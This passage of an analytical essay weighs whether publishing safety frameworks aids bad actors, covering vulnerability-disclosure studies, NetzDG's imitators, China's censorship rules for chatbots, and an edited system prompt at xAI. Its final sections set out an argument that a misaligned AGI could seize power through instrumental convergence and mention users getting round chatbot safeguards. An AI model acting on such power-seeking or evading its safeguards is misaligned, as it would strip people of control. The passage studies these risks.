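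Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have meant William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who had described the danger on television in November 1997. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traces al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) describes the ambition as longstanding and notes that bin Laden considered acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Bin Laden declared this in 1998, a year before the memo but after Cohen's broadcast, so the dates do not show which account is right. Al-Zawahiri may also have simplified the story, because he was trying to interest a colleague in the subject.

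Even so, the memo shows how it can be wrong to assume that a determined enemy already knows what a warning would teach. Al-Zawahiri claimed that al-Qaeda's leaders had overlooked biological weapons until their enemies kept talking about them. Before 1999, an official could reasonably have assumed that the leaders knew about these weapons, which had a long history and an extensive literature. The warnings influenced what the group tried to do, although they did not supply the expertise to make a weapon. A governance framework could have a similar effect without containing any technical secrets.

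One memo cannot show how often this happens. Cohen also gave his audience a vivid picture of a particular threat, whereas the four levels are abstract and most people will never hear of them. A closer parallel would be a head of government announcing a framework on television, along with a list of the country's weakest institutions.

### Counting attacks before and after disclosure

Software is one of the few fields in which researchers have counted attacks before and after a disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, began with a model in which the total number of attacks on a flaw is

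$$A = N\,m\,k$$

Here $N$ is the number of potential attackers, $m$ is the share of them who know about the flaw, and $k$ is the number of attacks that each of those makes. In these terms, the already-known reply claims that $m$ is close to 1 before publication and therefore can't rise much. But $k$ can change too, because it depends on the attacker's profit:

$$\text{profit} = \rho k n(1-\theta) - C_0 - ck$$

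The share of machines with the flaw is $n$, and $\theta$ is the share whose owners have patched it. Each successful attack is worth $\rho$, each attempt costs $c$, and $C_0$ is the cost of developing or acquiring an attack tool. Publishing the means of attack can lower $C_0$, so people who already knew of a flaw may start to exploit it. A patch raises $\theta$, which leaves fewer machines open to attack.

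To measure these effects, Arora and colleagues used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They followed 328 flaws through nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were secret, some were public without a patch, and some were public with a patch. The honeypots recorded attacks on only 44 of the 328.

In a comparison of changes in attacks on published and secret flaws, publication added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and patching an already public flaw removed 0.48. These averages are fragile. Nearly all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight comparisons between periods, and the effect is close to zero in the last three. In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11, and patching appeared to increase attacks. The results suggest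 that publication led to more attacks, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

The study also provides some support for the reply that attackers already know. In 37 of the 153 instances in which a flaw drew attacks during one of the periods, the flaw was still secret, so some attackers evidently knew about it before it was disclosed. However, Arora and colleagues drew their sample from a database of disclosed flaws, which excludes any that stayed secret. If people disclosed some flaws because they had noticed attacks, the sample would make prior knowledge look more common than it was.

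Arora and colleagues infer that a patch reveals information that helps attackers build their tools. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but only 16 days after when there was one. Publishing a remedy may therefore help explain the weakness to attackers, which puts people who are slow to adopt the remedy at risk.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full disclosure, compared with limited disclosure, brought attacks earlier, spread them through more of the target population, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. The total volume of attacks did not change, but the earlier timing suggests that attackers did learn something, and early attacks can do more damage because fewer defenders are ready for them. The effect was greater when many flaws were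 revealed at once, and Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may target periods when security staff are busy.

Neither result carries over directly to governance frameworks. An attacker can learn exactly where to strike from a published flaw but not from the four levels, so a framework would probably cause a much smaller rise in harmful activity. But societies have no equivalent of automatic software updates, so any protection that follows a framework may arrive much more slowly, if at all. Researchers also lack a honeypot for political manipulation that could measure either effect.

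### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the few malicious readers who do learn something. Suppose that 1,000 well-intentioned people read a framework. Of these, 80% learn something new, 5% of those who learn something act on it, and each act does 1 unit of good. The benefit is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 40$$

Suppose that 20 malicious people read it as well. A share $p$ of them learn something new, half of those act on it, and each act does 30 units of harm. The harm is

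$$20 \times p \times 0.5 \times 30 = 300p$$

Benefit and harm are equal when $300p = 40$, so the break-even value of $p$ is about 13%.

| Malicious readers who already know | Malicious readers who learn something ($p$) | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 15 | +25 |
| 90% | 10% | 30 | +10 |
| About 87% | About 13% | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 60 | −20 |

In every row, most malicious readers already know what the framework teaches, yet the net effect can be positive or negative. An increase from 10% to 20% means that four of the twenty malicious readers learn something instead of two. The evidence about Myanmar, milk and software flaws is too imprecise to show which case applies to a real framework.

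The other numbers matter just as much. If only 3% of the well-intentioned learners act, the benefit falls to 24, and publication does net harm even when 90% of malicious readers already know the material. If each malicious act does 10 units of harm instead of 30, the break-even value of $p$ rises to 40%, and the reply becomes much easier to defend. The calculation also counts only harm from learning, so it leaves out the harm done by a ruler who learns nothing but cites the framework to justify repression. That most malicious readers already know the material therefore does not settle whether publication improves safety.

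## Have protective rules been copied for repression?

Even if a government already knows how to censor, it can borrow a justification by telling its critics that a respected democracy does the same. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) shows how this can happen. The law governs speech on social media rather than AI as such, but it concerns content moderation, which is largely automated and is the example Hou and Green use.

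### What the German law required

Germany's parliament approved NetzDG on 30 June 2017, and the law took full effect on 1 January 2018. The government had decided that platforms, despite their voluntary promises, were not removing enough of the illegal hate speech that followed the 2015 refugee crisis. The new duties applied to platforms with more than 2 million registered users in Germany, Human Rights Watch reported in early 2018.

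A platform had to set up a complaints procedure and judge each reported post against 22 provisions of the criminal code, from insulting public office to threats of violence. It had 24 hours to block or remove a "manifestly unlawful" post, and a week or more if the case needed investigation. It could refer hard cases to a body that the industry would fund and the government would authorise. It also had to give users reasons for its decisions and publish a report every six months.

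Fines could reach €5 million for a responsible individual and €50 million for a company. According to Human Rights Watch, a company could be fined for lacking a proper complaints system or failing to publish its report, but not for one wrong decision about a post. *Militant Moralism* (Donaldson, 2024) reports that the authorities fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for underreporting complaints. The law gave users no judicial appeal when a platform removed their lawful posts, which was one of Human Rights Watch's main objections.

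### Counting the copies

Justitia, a Danish think tank that promotes the rule of law and fundamental rights, published two reports on the law's influence abroad. In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Mchangama and Fiss (2019) counted 13 countries, plus the European Union, that had adopted or proposed broadly similar rules. In a sequel of the same title, Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020) added twelve more countries, including Egypt, for a total of 25 plus the EU.

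Both reports looked for intermediary liability, which makes a platform legally responsible for what its users post. For each country, they recorded what triggers removal, who can demand it, the deadline, whether the rules were in force, and whether the proposal or debate mentioned NetzDG. The standard for inclusion was loose. The sequel counts countries that followed the German template "whether by conscious policy or not", and includes bills as well as laws.

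The table sorts the 25 countries by their link to NetzDG and by the freedom ratings that the reports take from Freedom House, an American research and advocacy organisation.

| Link to NetzDG | Not free | Partly free | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Officials or legislators cited it** | Belarus, Honduras, Russia, Turkey, Venezuela | Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore | Austria, France, United Kingdom |
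| **Drafters drew on Singapore's law, which has a link to it** | | Cambodia, Nigeria | |
| **Resemblance only** | Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Vietnam | India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mali, Morocco | Australia |

Only the jurisdictions in the top row, where the EU also belongs, directly cited the German law, NetzDG. Austria's place there is debatable, because the sequel counts it as citing NetzDG in one passage but not in another. Austria's bill does not mention the German law, but its government referred to "the experience of the German and French initiatives" when it notified the European Commission. Three of the four free countries cited NetzDG, so citing it is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

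The bottom row is weak evidence of influence. Kenya's guidelines took effect on 1 July 2017, the day after the German vote, although the German bill had been public since the spring. Australia legislated after an Australian gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Many governments wanted to control social media at the time, and similar worries can produce similar laws without copying. Cambodia, in the middle row, had started work on its cybercrime law in 2010.

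Similarity between two laws can be misleading evidence of copying, as a later Russian measure shows. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Social media platforms to hand over user data in Russian crackdown* (2024) reports that Russia's lower house of parliament voted in 2024 to make large social networks give user data to the FSB security service on request. In 2020, Germany's parliament had approved a duty to send some user data to the federal police. But Russia had required companies to store users' communications since 2016, according to Human Rights Watch (2017), so it did not need a German example.

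Other organisations repeat Justitia's count, so their agreement adds little independent support. In early 2018, however, before Justitia's first report, Human Rights Watch named Russia, Singapore and the Philippines as countries citing the German law.

### Russia, Turkey and Singapore

Russian legislators moved fastest. On 12 July 2017, twelve days after the German vote, members of Vladimir Putin's United Russia party introduced a proposal to regulate social networks. In an explanatory note, they wrote that they were following Germany's example, The Moscow Times (2017) reported, citing the news outlet RBC.

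Meduza's *Russian lawmakers want to force social networks to delete all 'illegal content'* describes the same threshold of 2 million users, the same 24-hour deadline, an online complaints form and regular public reports, which the Russian version required every three months. Together with the explanatory note, these matches leave little doubt that the rules were copied. But the proposal omitted the extra week for unclear cases and also covered "inaccurate information". As Meduza read the proposal, platforms would have to delete whatever users reported, so users would decide what was illegal.

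Accounts conflict on whether Russia passed the bill. Mchangama and Kosseff (2026), in *How Hate-Speech Laws Crush Dissent Everywhere*, write that it did, but The New York Times' *Russia, Accused of Faking News, Unfurls Its Own 'Fake News' Bill* (2018) still described it as a proposal a year after its introduction.

In March 2019 Putin signed two other laws, against false information and against disrespect for the state. They let the state media regulator, Roskomnadzor, demand the removal of content and have websites blocked. *Russia advances legislation on fake news* (2019), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, reports that registered news outlets would get a chance to remove an offending report before being blocked, while unregistered sites would get no warning. Russian politicians had borrowed a design as well as a justification in 2017, but this procedure owes little to NetzDG, under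 which companies judged the posts. The Kremlin still defended the 2019 laws by saying that many countries, including European ones, regulate such content harshly.

Turkey's parliament passed its social media law on 29 July 2020, after a series of allegedly insulting tweets about President Erdoğan's daughter and son-in-law. A government spokesperson said that "we looked at Germany as our starting point". The law required platforms with more than a million daily users to appoint a local representative, store user data in Turkey and respond to complaints or court orders within 48 hours. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, courts could order internet providers to cut a disobedient platform's bandwidth by up to 90%, which would make it practically unusable (EFF, 2020). The law also covered news sites.

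Turkish legislators also cited a French initiative, probably the Avia law against online hate, even though France's Constitutional Council had struck down much of that law on 18 June, six weeks before the Turkish vote. The Council found that the law's short deadlines and heavy penalties would encourage platforms to delete lawful posts.

Singapore's link to NetzDG is looser. Two ministries mentioned the law alongside those of other countries in a paper on false news, and in May 2019 parliament adopted an act against online falsehoods. The act lets a minister order a platform to correct or disable a statement, and a platform that refuses faces a fine. German platforms had to apply existing criminal law, whereas the Singaporean minister decides whether a statement is false and whether removing it serves the public interest. During the debate, the ruling party's policy forum cited a Human Rights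 Watch report critical of Singapore as an example of a deliberate falsehood.

The rules differ most in who decides:

| | Platforms covered | Who decides what goes | Deadline | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany, 2017** | Over 2 million registered users | The platform, under the criminal code | 24 hours, or a week or more for unclear cases | Up to €50 million |
| **Russia, 2017 proposal** | Over 2 million registered users | In effect, the user who complains | 24 hours | Up to 50 million rubles (about $830,000) |
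| **Turkey, 2020** | Over 1 million daily users | Courts, and platforms answering complaints | 48 hours | Fines, advertising bans, reduced bandwidth |
| **Singapore, 2019** | Online intermediaries | A minister | None specified | Fines |

Some politicians who cited NetzDG described it wrongly. Malaysia's communications minister called it Germany's "anti-fake news law" when his own country adopted one, although NetzDG did not specifically cover false news. In Venezuela, a senior member of the constituent assembly said that NetzDG made companies delete messages that users reported as offensive. The Venezuelan law then gave platforms six hours to remove hate speech and threatened people who incited hatred with 10 to 20 years in prison. These politicians either had not learned how NetzDG worked or did not care, but they could still use it to justify their own laws.

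### Would they have done it without Germany?

EFF accepts that hostility to free speech in Turkey, Russia, Venezuela, Singapore and the Philippines long predates NetzDG, but argues that the German law "surely provides legitimacy" for further restrictions. Justitia takes a similar view. Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of the governments could have tightened their laws anyway, and Mchangama and Alkiviadou say it would be misleading to blame Germany for draconian laws elsewhere. The remaining disagreement is over how much difference the added legitimacy made.

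Censorship would certainly have continued without Germany's NetzDG. Russia had created a website blacklist in the name of protecting children, which Reporters Without Borders said had opened the way to blocking without a court decision. The human rights group Agora estimated that Russia blocked an average of 244 websites a day in 2017, before NetzDG had taken full effect (The Moscow Times, 2018). Turkey had already blocked several hundred thousand sites by 2020.

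Politicians who could not cite NetzDG could also have cited other justifications. Russia fined a blogger under a law against rehabilitating Nazism for a 2014 post that said the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly invaded Poland. That law's sponsors had answered critics by pointing to similar laws in Germany, Austria and France. Mchangama and Kosseff also recall that Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, warned in 1950 that totalitarian states would exploit bans on hateful speech. She observed that communist governments in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were already citing their treaty obligations to suppress fascism as an excuse for censorship.

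But the alternatives were less useful than NetzDG. Matthias Kettemann, a German researcher, told the Committee to Protect Journalists in *Germany revisits influential internet law as amendment raises privacy implications* that NetzDG was one of the first laws to force platforms to delete content the state considered illegal. Older European speech laws, such as those against Nazi propaganda, were a weaker precedent for forcing platforms to act. China and Russia could supply other models of control, and AidData's *Innovators and Emulators* treats Turkey as a country that emulates them. However, a Turkish politician would be unlikely to reassure EU officials by citing China.

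A justification affects a law's fate only if somebody could otherwise have obstructed the law, and some of these laws did meet opposition. Kyrgyzstan's president sent his country's bill back to parliament for a review that included human rights, Malaysia repealed its law after a change of government, and Pakistan promised a consultation when large technology companies threatened to leave. A respectable precedent could win over a hesitant legislator in such a country, or embarrass a European diplomat who wanted to object. In the model of software attacks by Arora and colleagues, such a precedent would correspond to making an attack easier without increasing the number of attackers who know how to carry one out.

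None of these accounts shows that a bill passed because its supporters cited Germany. Better evidence would be a government that revived an abandoned bill after the German vote, or a legislator who changed sides and gave NetzDG as the reason. The Russian proposal comes closest because its timing and details indicate that its drafters took the design from Germany, but we don't know what they would have done without it. NetzDG probably made some restrictions easier to defend, but how much easier is unknown.

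### Effects in Germany and missing safeguards

NetzDG's benefits in Germany are uncertain too. In the first half of 2020, users reported 388,824 items to YouTube under the law, and the company removed 90,814 of them, or 23%. Twitter removed 16% of the content reported to it. Facebook received far fewer reports and removed 2,308 of the 6,038 posts identified in them. Germany's justice minister said there was no evidence that platforms were blocking lawful speech. The removal rates don't show whether they were, because outsiders could not check whether the deleted posts were illegal.

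NetzDG may have had more influence on the platforms' own rules. Facebook deleted 2.5 million posts worldwide under its hate speech ban in the first quarter of 2018 and more than 20 million in the second quarter of 2020. The share that its software detected before any user complained rose from 38% to 94.5%. Mchangama and Alkiviadou attribute part of the change to pressure from NetzDG and laws modeled on it, but the pandemic also contributed, because Facebook sent its moderators home and relied more on automation. A study for the Council of Europe likewise describes the law's effect on content as indirect but substantial.

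Kettemann, who had thought the law unconstitutional, said in 2020 that there was no evidence it had been disastrous for free speech in Germany. He added that nobody had the data to say whether it had improved the internet. He was more worried about other countries that used the German template as a "fig leaf" for their own versions and left out its legal protections.

Some of those protections were in the text of NetzDG itself. It relied on offences that German criminal law already defined, while many of the copies covered vague categories such as false information. NetzDG also allowed more time for difficult cases. Kettemann advises legislators to limit removal duties to serious crimes and to involve the courts, but a government that copies the law can easily ignore that advice or shorten the deadlines.

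Other protections depend on institutions outside the text of the law. Germany's president delayed signing the 2020 amendment on user data because he doubted that it was constitutional. A foreign country can copy a German law in full and still lack a president or court willing to challenge it on constitutional grounds.

All of this borrowing involved rules about online speech, and it does not show that any government has cited the EU's AI Act, its Digital Services Act or "AI safety" to justify restricting dissent. Donaldson argues that the final text of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms across the EU, closely followed the spirit of Germany's NetzDG. So if another government now adopts similar rules, resemblance alone will not show whether it copied Germany, the EU or one of the earlier imitators. An explanatory note like the Russian one of 2017 would be much better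 evidence.

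## Do methods for aligning AI serve whoever sets the values?

A law such as NetzDG controls speech through companies that judge posts one at a time. A government can control what chatbots tell people more directly by requiring companies to train their models to follow its rules. Every user then receives answers that comply with those rules. Researchers developed the training methods largely to prevent harm, such as stopping a model from explaining how to make a bomb. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that a censor can use the same methods to withhold political opinions or historical facts.

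Every alignment method suppresses or alters some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. The second criterion is broad, since a company that quietly trained its chatbot to favour its own products might meet it. They concentrate on governments, which can compel companies by law, and on the companies that train large models. They set aside smaller developers who adapt existing models, because these have fewer resources and reach fewer people.

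### Three points of control

Developers can choose the text from which a model learns, train the resulting model further, or intervene while people are using it. Ball and Hackemann rate what each stage demands of someone who wants to misuse it:

| Stage | Access needed | Computing resources | Expertise | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filtering training data** | The original training process | Very high | High | Fundamental |
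| **Training on preferences or principles** | The model's weights (its adjustable numbers) | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Persistent |
| **Controls at run time** | The running system | Negligible to moderate | Low to moderate | Superficial |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they show a plausible pattern in which cheaper control is also shallower.

Developers routinely filter training data to remove duplicates, personal information and unsafe pages. They match keywords and block certain sites, or they use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Keyword matching can remove most references to a particular event, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier and more skill. A model cannot provide information that was missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. Changing the filter substantially requires retraining the model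 from scratch, which few organisations can afford.

The documented political case comes from China. According to a July 2024 Financial Times report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, Chinese companies begin by weeding problematic information out of their training data. Ball and Hackemann add that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text considered safe for training. They also cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that language. Those studies show how far a state's influence can spread, but they are weak evidence that alignment methods are dual-use, because the government affected Western models by controlling what people could publish, without using an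 alignment method.

After the first round of training, developers teach a model which answers to prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI applied to GPT-2, the preferences come from human raters. A developer with a political aim can recruit sympathetic raters and brief them carefully. With constitutional AI, the developer only has to edit the written principles and repeat the training. The effect of either method lasts, but a modest amount of further training can undo it. Knowledge from the first round of training often remains in the model, and users sometimes find ways to reach it.

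Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest how much the later stages of training matter. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese in December 2024, while R1 did so for 30% in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so the original training data probably does not explain the difference. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 to reason at length before answering, and the comparison does not show how much of the drop the company intended.

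The quickest controls operate at run time. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes. Classifiers can also block some questions and answers. Neither control changes what the model knows. Ball and Hackemann recount how Financial Times journalists watched Yi-large, another Chinese model, generate an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders describes seeing DeepSeek erase its own text in a similar way. Both models could evidently still produce the forbidden answers, so the censorship probably came from a separate filter.

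### From socialist values to test questions

China's main rules on chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which several ministries issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". The measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. They therefore govern what the public can read but place few limits on the models' general capabilities.

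"Core Socialist Values" is too vague a phrase to train a model on, so a national cybersecurity committee, TC260, translated it into procedures. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and including terrorism, ethnic hatred, discrimination by age or health, and invasion of privacy. Elsewhere the document tells developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. Safety researchers in any country would endorse much of this. But developers who follow the document test for subversion the same way they test for age discrimination, with at least 50 questions on each.

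The requirements cover all three stages. Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and may not train on information that China's internet rules block. They must test the model's answers and correct failures by further training. At run time, they must check what users type and take measures such as suspending service for anyone who enters prohibited information three times in a row or five times in a day.

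*Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) made most of this a national standard, effective 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it. The standard suggests using the test questions to improve the model and then testing it again, which supports Ball and Hackemann's decision to treat the questions as part of training. In a preface to the English translation, a research centre at Georgetown University doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

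Ball and Hackemann also report that companies must prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. Those numbers come from a Wall Street Journal article of 16 July 2024. In the passage that Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes, the newspaper attributed the first range to unnamed "people familiar with the matter" and gave no separate source for the second. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) repeats the passage, so it is not independent confirmation.

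The published documents recommend much smaller collections:

| Type of question | Recommended minimum | Wall Street Journal report |
|---|---|---|
| **General safety tests** | 2,000 | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| **Questions the model must refuse** | 500 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| **Questions the model must answer** | 500 | No figure |

The two columns are compatible, since the documents set only minimums. Regulators may ask for more in private, or companies may prepare more to be safe. The newspaper also reported that about half of the required refusals concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The published documents call for at least 20 refusal questions on each of 17 risks, but only about three of those risks directly concern the political order. A company could therefore meet the written minimum with about 60 political questions out of 500. If the newspaper's sources were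 right, the review is far more political than the documents require.

An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that officials carried out the review in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time for unclear reasons, consulted other companies, and passed on its second attempt after several months. Developers who have to guess at the rules have reason to censor more than the rules require. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) repeats the newspaper's account without adding a second source.

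AI models in China cannot refuse every political question. TC260's text requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroes. The Financial Times simplified this rule when it reported that models may reject no more than 5% of the questions put to them. To meet both limits, a company needs a model that talks about Chinese politics in an acceptable way, which goes beyond censorship into what Ball and Hackemann call manipulation.

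This bears on an objection they raise themselves, that governments have other means of censorship. China blocked websites for two decades before it regulated chatbots, and it keeps Western models out of the country. But bans and keyword filters can only remove material, not write a fluent, approved answer to a question about Chinese history. Without alignment methods, the government would have had to keep chatbots from the public or tolerate answers it could not predict. It is harder to say whether alignment left Chinese users worse off, because the alternative might have been no legal chatbot at all.

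The most overtly political project is a chatbot based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy. A research institute under China's internet regulator built it, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*. Ball and Hackemann place it in the second stage. That classification is uncertain because the news reports describe what material the institute used but not at which stage.

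### Who changed Grok?

In the best-known case outside China, Elon Musk said publicly that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. According to Ball and Hackemann, the subjects included left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann say that xAI had deliberately realigned the chatbot to promote Musk's political agenda. But xAI said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that an unauthorised change to the system prompt on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt got around the company's review process. It adds that xAI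 had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Ball and Hackemann's own source for the May episode, a New York Times article, attributes it to an employee in its headline.

xAI's account of its own failure is not conclusive, and none of these reports establishes who wanted the change or why. The May episode is therefore poor evidence that Musk ordered a political realignment, but better evidence that a realignment takes little effort. On either account, somebody changed what Grok told the public by editing a short text. xAI responded by publishing its system prompts and promising stricter review.

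Controlling the prompt did not give the company precise control of the answers. Ball and Hackemann report that a later instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll in May, and that xAI did not clarify whether its prompt change was responsible. These failures fit the low rating for depth in Ball and Hackemann's table. They also illustrate why Ball and Hackemann oppose ending alignment research. A poorly aligned chatbot can do unintended harm. They cite reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots, and the help that criminals could get from a model without safeguards.

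Courts and laws restrain some of the people who might misuse alignment. Ball and Hackemann point to the European Union, whose AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict manipulation and require transparency. In the United States, they think the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, although they describe political pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity. The Constitution might also protect an owner who chose to slant his own model. American users who dislike the result can switch to another chatbot, so Ball and Hackemann want to preserve competition between models. Chinese users have less choice because the law requires models to be censored rather than protecting users from censorship.

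### Takeover or misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a greater harm than censorship. They argue that a future AGI capable of dominating humanity would be dangerous whether or not its developers managed to align it.

Suppose first that the AGI is misaligned. Power and resources help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The AGI would therefore have a reason to take control from people, who might otherwise interfere with it.

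Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections. The first is that a moderate amount of power may be enough for most purposes, so seizing all of it isn't worth the drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that a system with an open-ended goal, such as maximizing pleasure, could always use more resources. The second is that an AGI might follow a collection of learned habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. They expect it to plan anyway because planning is so useful, and add that its habits could include seeking power. They claim only that these replies make the danger credible.

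An aligned AGI will help its operators even if they want to rule everybody else. A misaligned one would be much less useful to them, since they could not rely on it to carry out a long plan. Successfully aligning AGI, which prevents it from taking over, therefore makes a takeover by people more feasible.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this dilemma does not make catastrophe inevitable, because alignment does not by definition lead to misuse, nor misalignment to takeover. Misuse endangers those outside the group whose goals the system follows, because the system ignores their interests. If that group includes every being whose interests matter morally, alignment does not in itself imply misuse. A misaligned system may pose less danger of takeover if it does not plan, or if its goals are limited in time and scope.

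Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough for a dictator to depend on it. Another might be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic act, yet still liable to turn on its makers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung further distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares its controllers' present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it continues to follow their goals as those goals change. A dynamically aligned system would keep serving a leader who turned violent. A statically aligned one might not, but it could become misaligned as people's goals changed.

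How much misuse an alignment technique adds depends on who can apply it and to what kind of system. Anyone who talks to a chatbot can look for wording that gets around its safeguards. Training it further requires more access, and changing its internal activity directly requires the weights, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes them or somebody steals them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, which creates a tradeoff because reducing the danger from misaligned AI tends to increase the danger from misuse. They base this conclusion on how the techniques work, not on measurements of misuse, and acknowledge that it is speculative. China's rules and Grok support one part of their argument, that developers and the governments with power over them will use alignment for their own ends, but both cases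 fall far short of catastrophe.

Some of the support comes from people who built the methods. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to make models harmless with less human labour. In a passage that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote, they acknowledged that the method lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Saving labour has this effect because a company that relies on human raters has to recruit and instruct people, some of whom might object to the task or tell a journalist about it. Using written principles instead lets the company involve far fewer people.

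Bai and colleagues could not have relied on Hou and Green's reply that malicious actors already know the material, because they were publishing a new procedure. Someone who already knew which opinions to suppress could still gain from a cheaper way to suppress them.

### Ways out of the tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name several approaches that might reduce one danger without increasing the other. Some follow from their objections to the dilemma: systems that rely on habits instead of planning, goals with clear limits, and alignment with the interests of everyone. Under the last approach, somebody must still decide what everyone's interests are and how to weigh them, and whoever controls the training can later change that decision.

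An AGI might also refuse to be misused, and a very capable one could be hard to force. But buyers want an assistant that does what they ask, and many safety researchers want a system to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it after building it. A new owner could use that corrigibility to redirect the system.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness research more promising. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, without choosing what the behaviour should be. If it succeeded, users could not talk a model out of its safeguards, which for a censor include refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view that ways around a model's restrictions serve as insurance for freedom, much as software for evading internet blocks does under repressive governments. Robustness would remove these workarounds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum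 and Dung concede in a footnote that people could not redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals had been badly chosen. Robustness therefore helps against malicious users but does little against a malicious developer or government, and would make their choices harder to evade.

They place most hope in social measures. Slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments before release, and making developers liable for harm could each reduce the danger of both takeover and misuse. This is plausible where the regulator wants to prevent misuse. China already requires developers to assess their models, report the results and submit to official tests, and it uses these requirements to enforce political conformity as well as ordinary safety. So governance frameworks can reduce both dangers only if somebody can also restrain the people who administer them.

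Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property*, question whether training a model can prevent misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades the recipient to open a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm lies in the linked page, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences, such as email scanners, belong mainly outside the model.

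Narayanan and Kapoor's argument casts much more doubt on alignment as a defence against criminals than on its usefulness to a censor. A chatbot cannot tell from a request whether an email will carry a harmful link, but it can usually tell that a question is about the Tiananmen Square massacre, because the subject is in the question. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and a censor treats political content the same way. Users can still disguise a subject with euphemisms, and true statements arranged to mislead would be as hard for a censor to detect as for anyone else. But a state that mostly wants to suppress known topics needs its models to do something easier than preventing fraud.

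Moving the defences outside the model does not remove the dual-use problem either, because usage records that could expose a fraudster could also identify a dissident in another country. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies hosting a model should monitor how people use it and report misuse, since an investigator who can see hundreds of requests from one account has far more context than a model judging a single question. China's standard likewise requires companies to watch for repeated prohibited questions and employ monitoring staff.

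## Can safety work raise risk when nobody intends harm?

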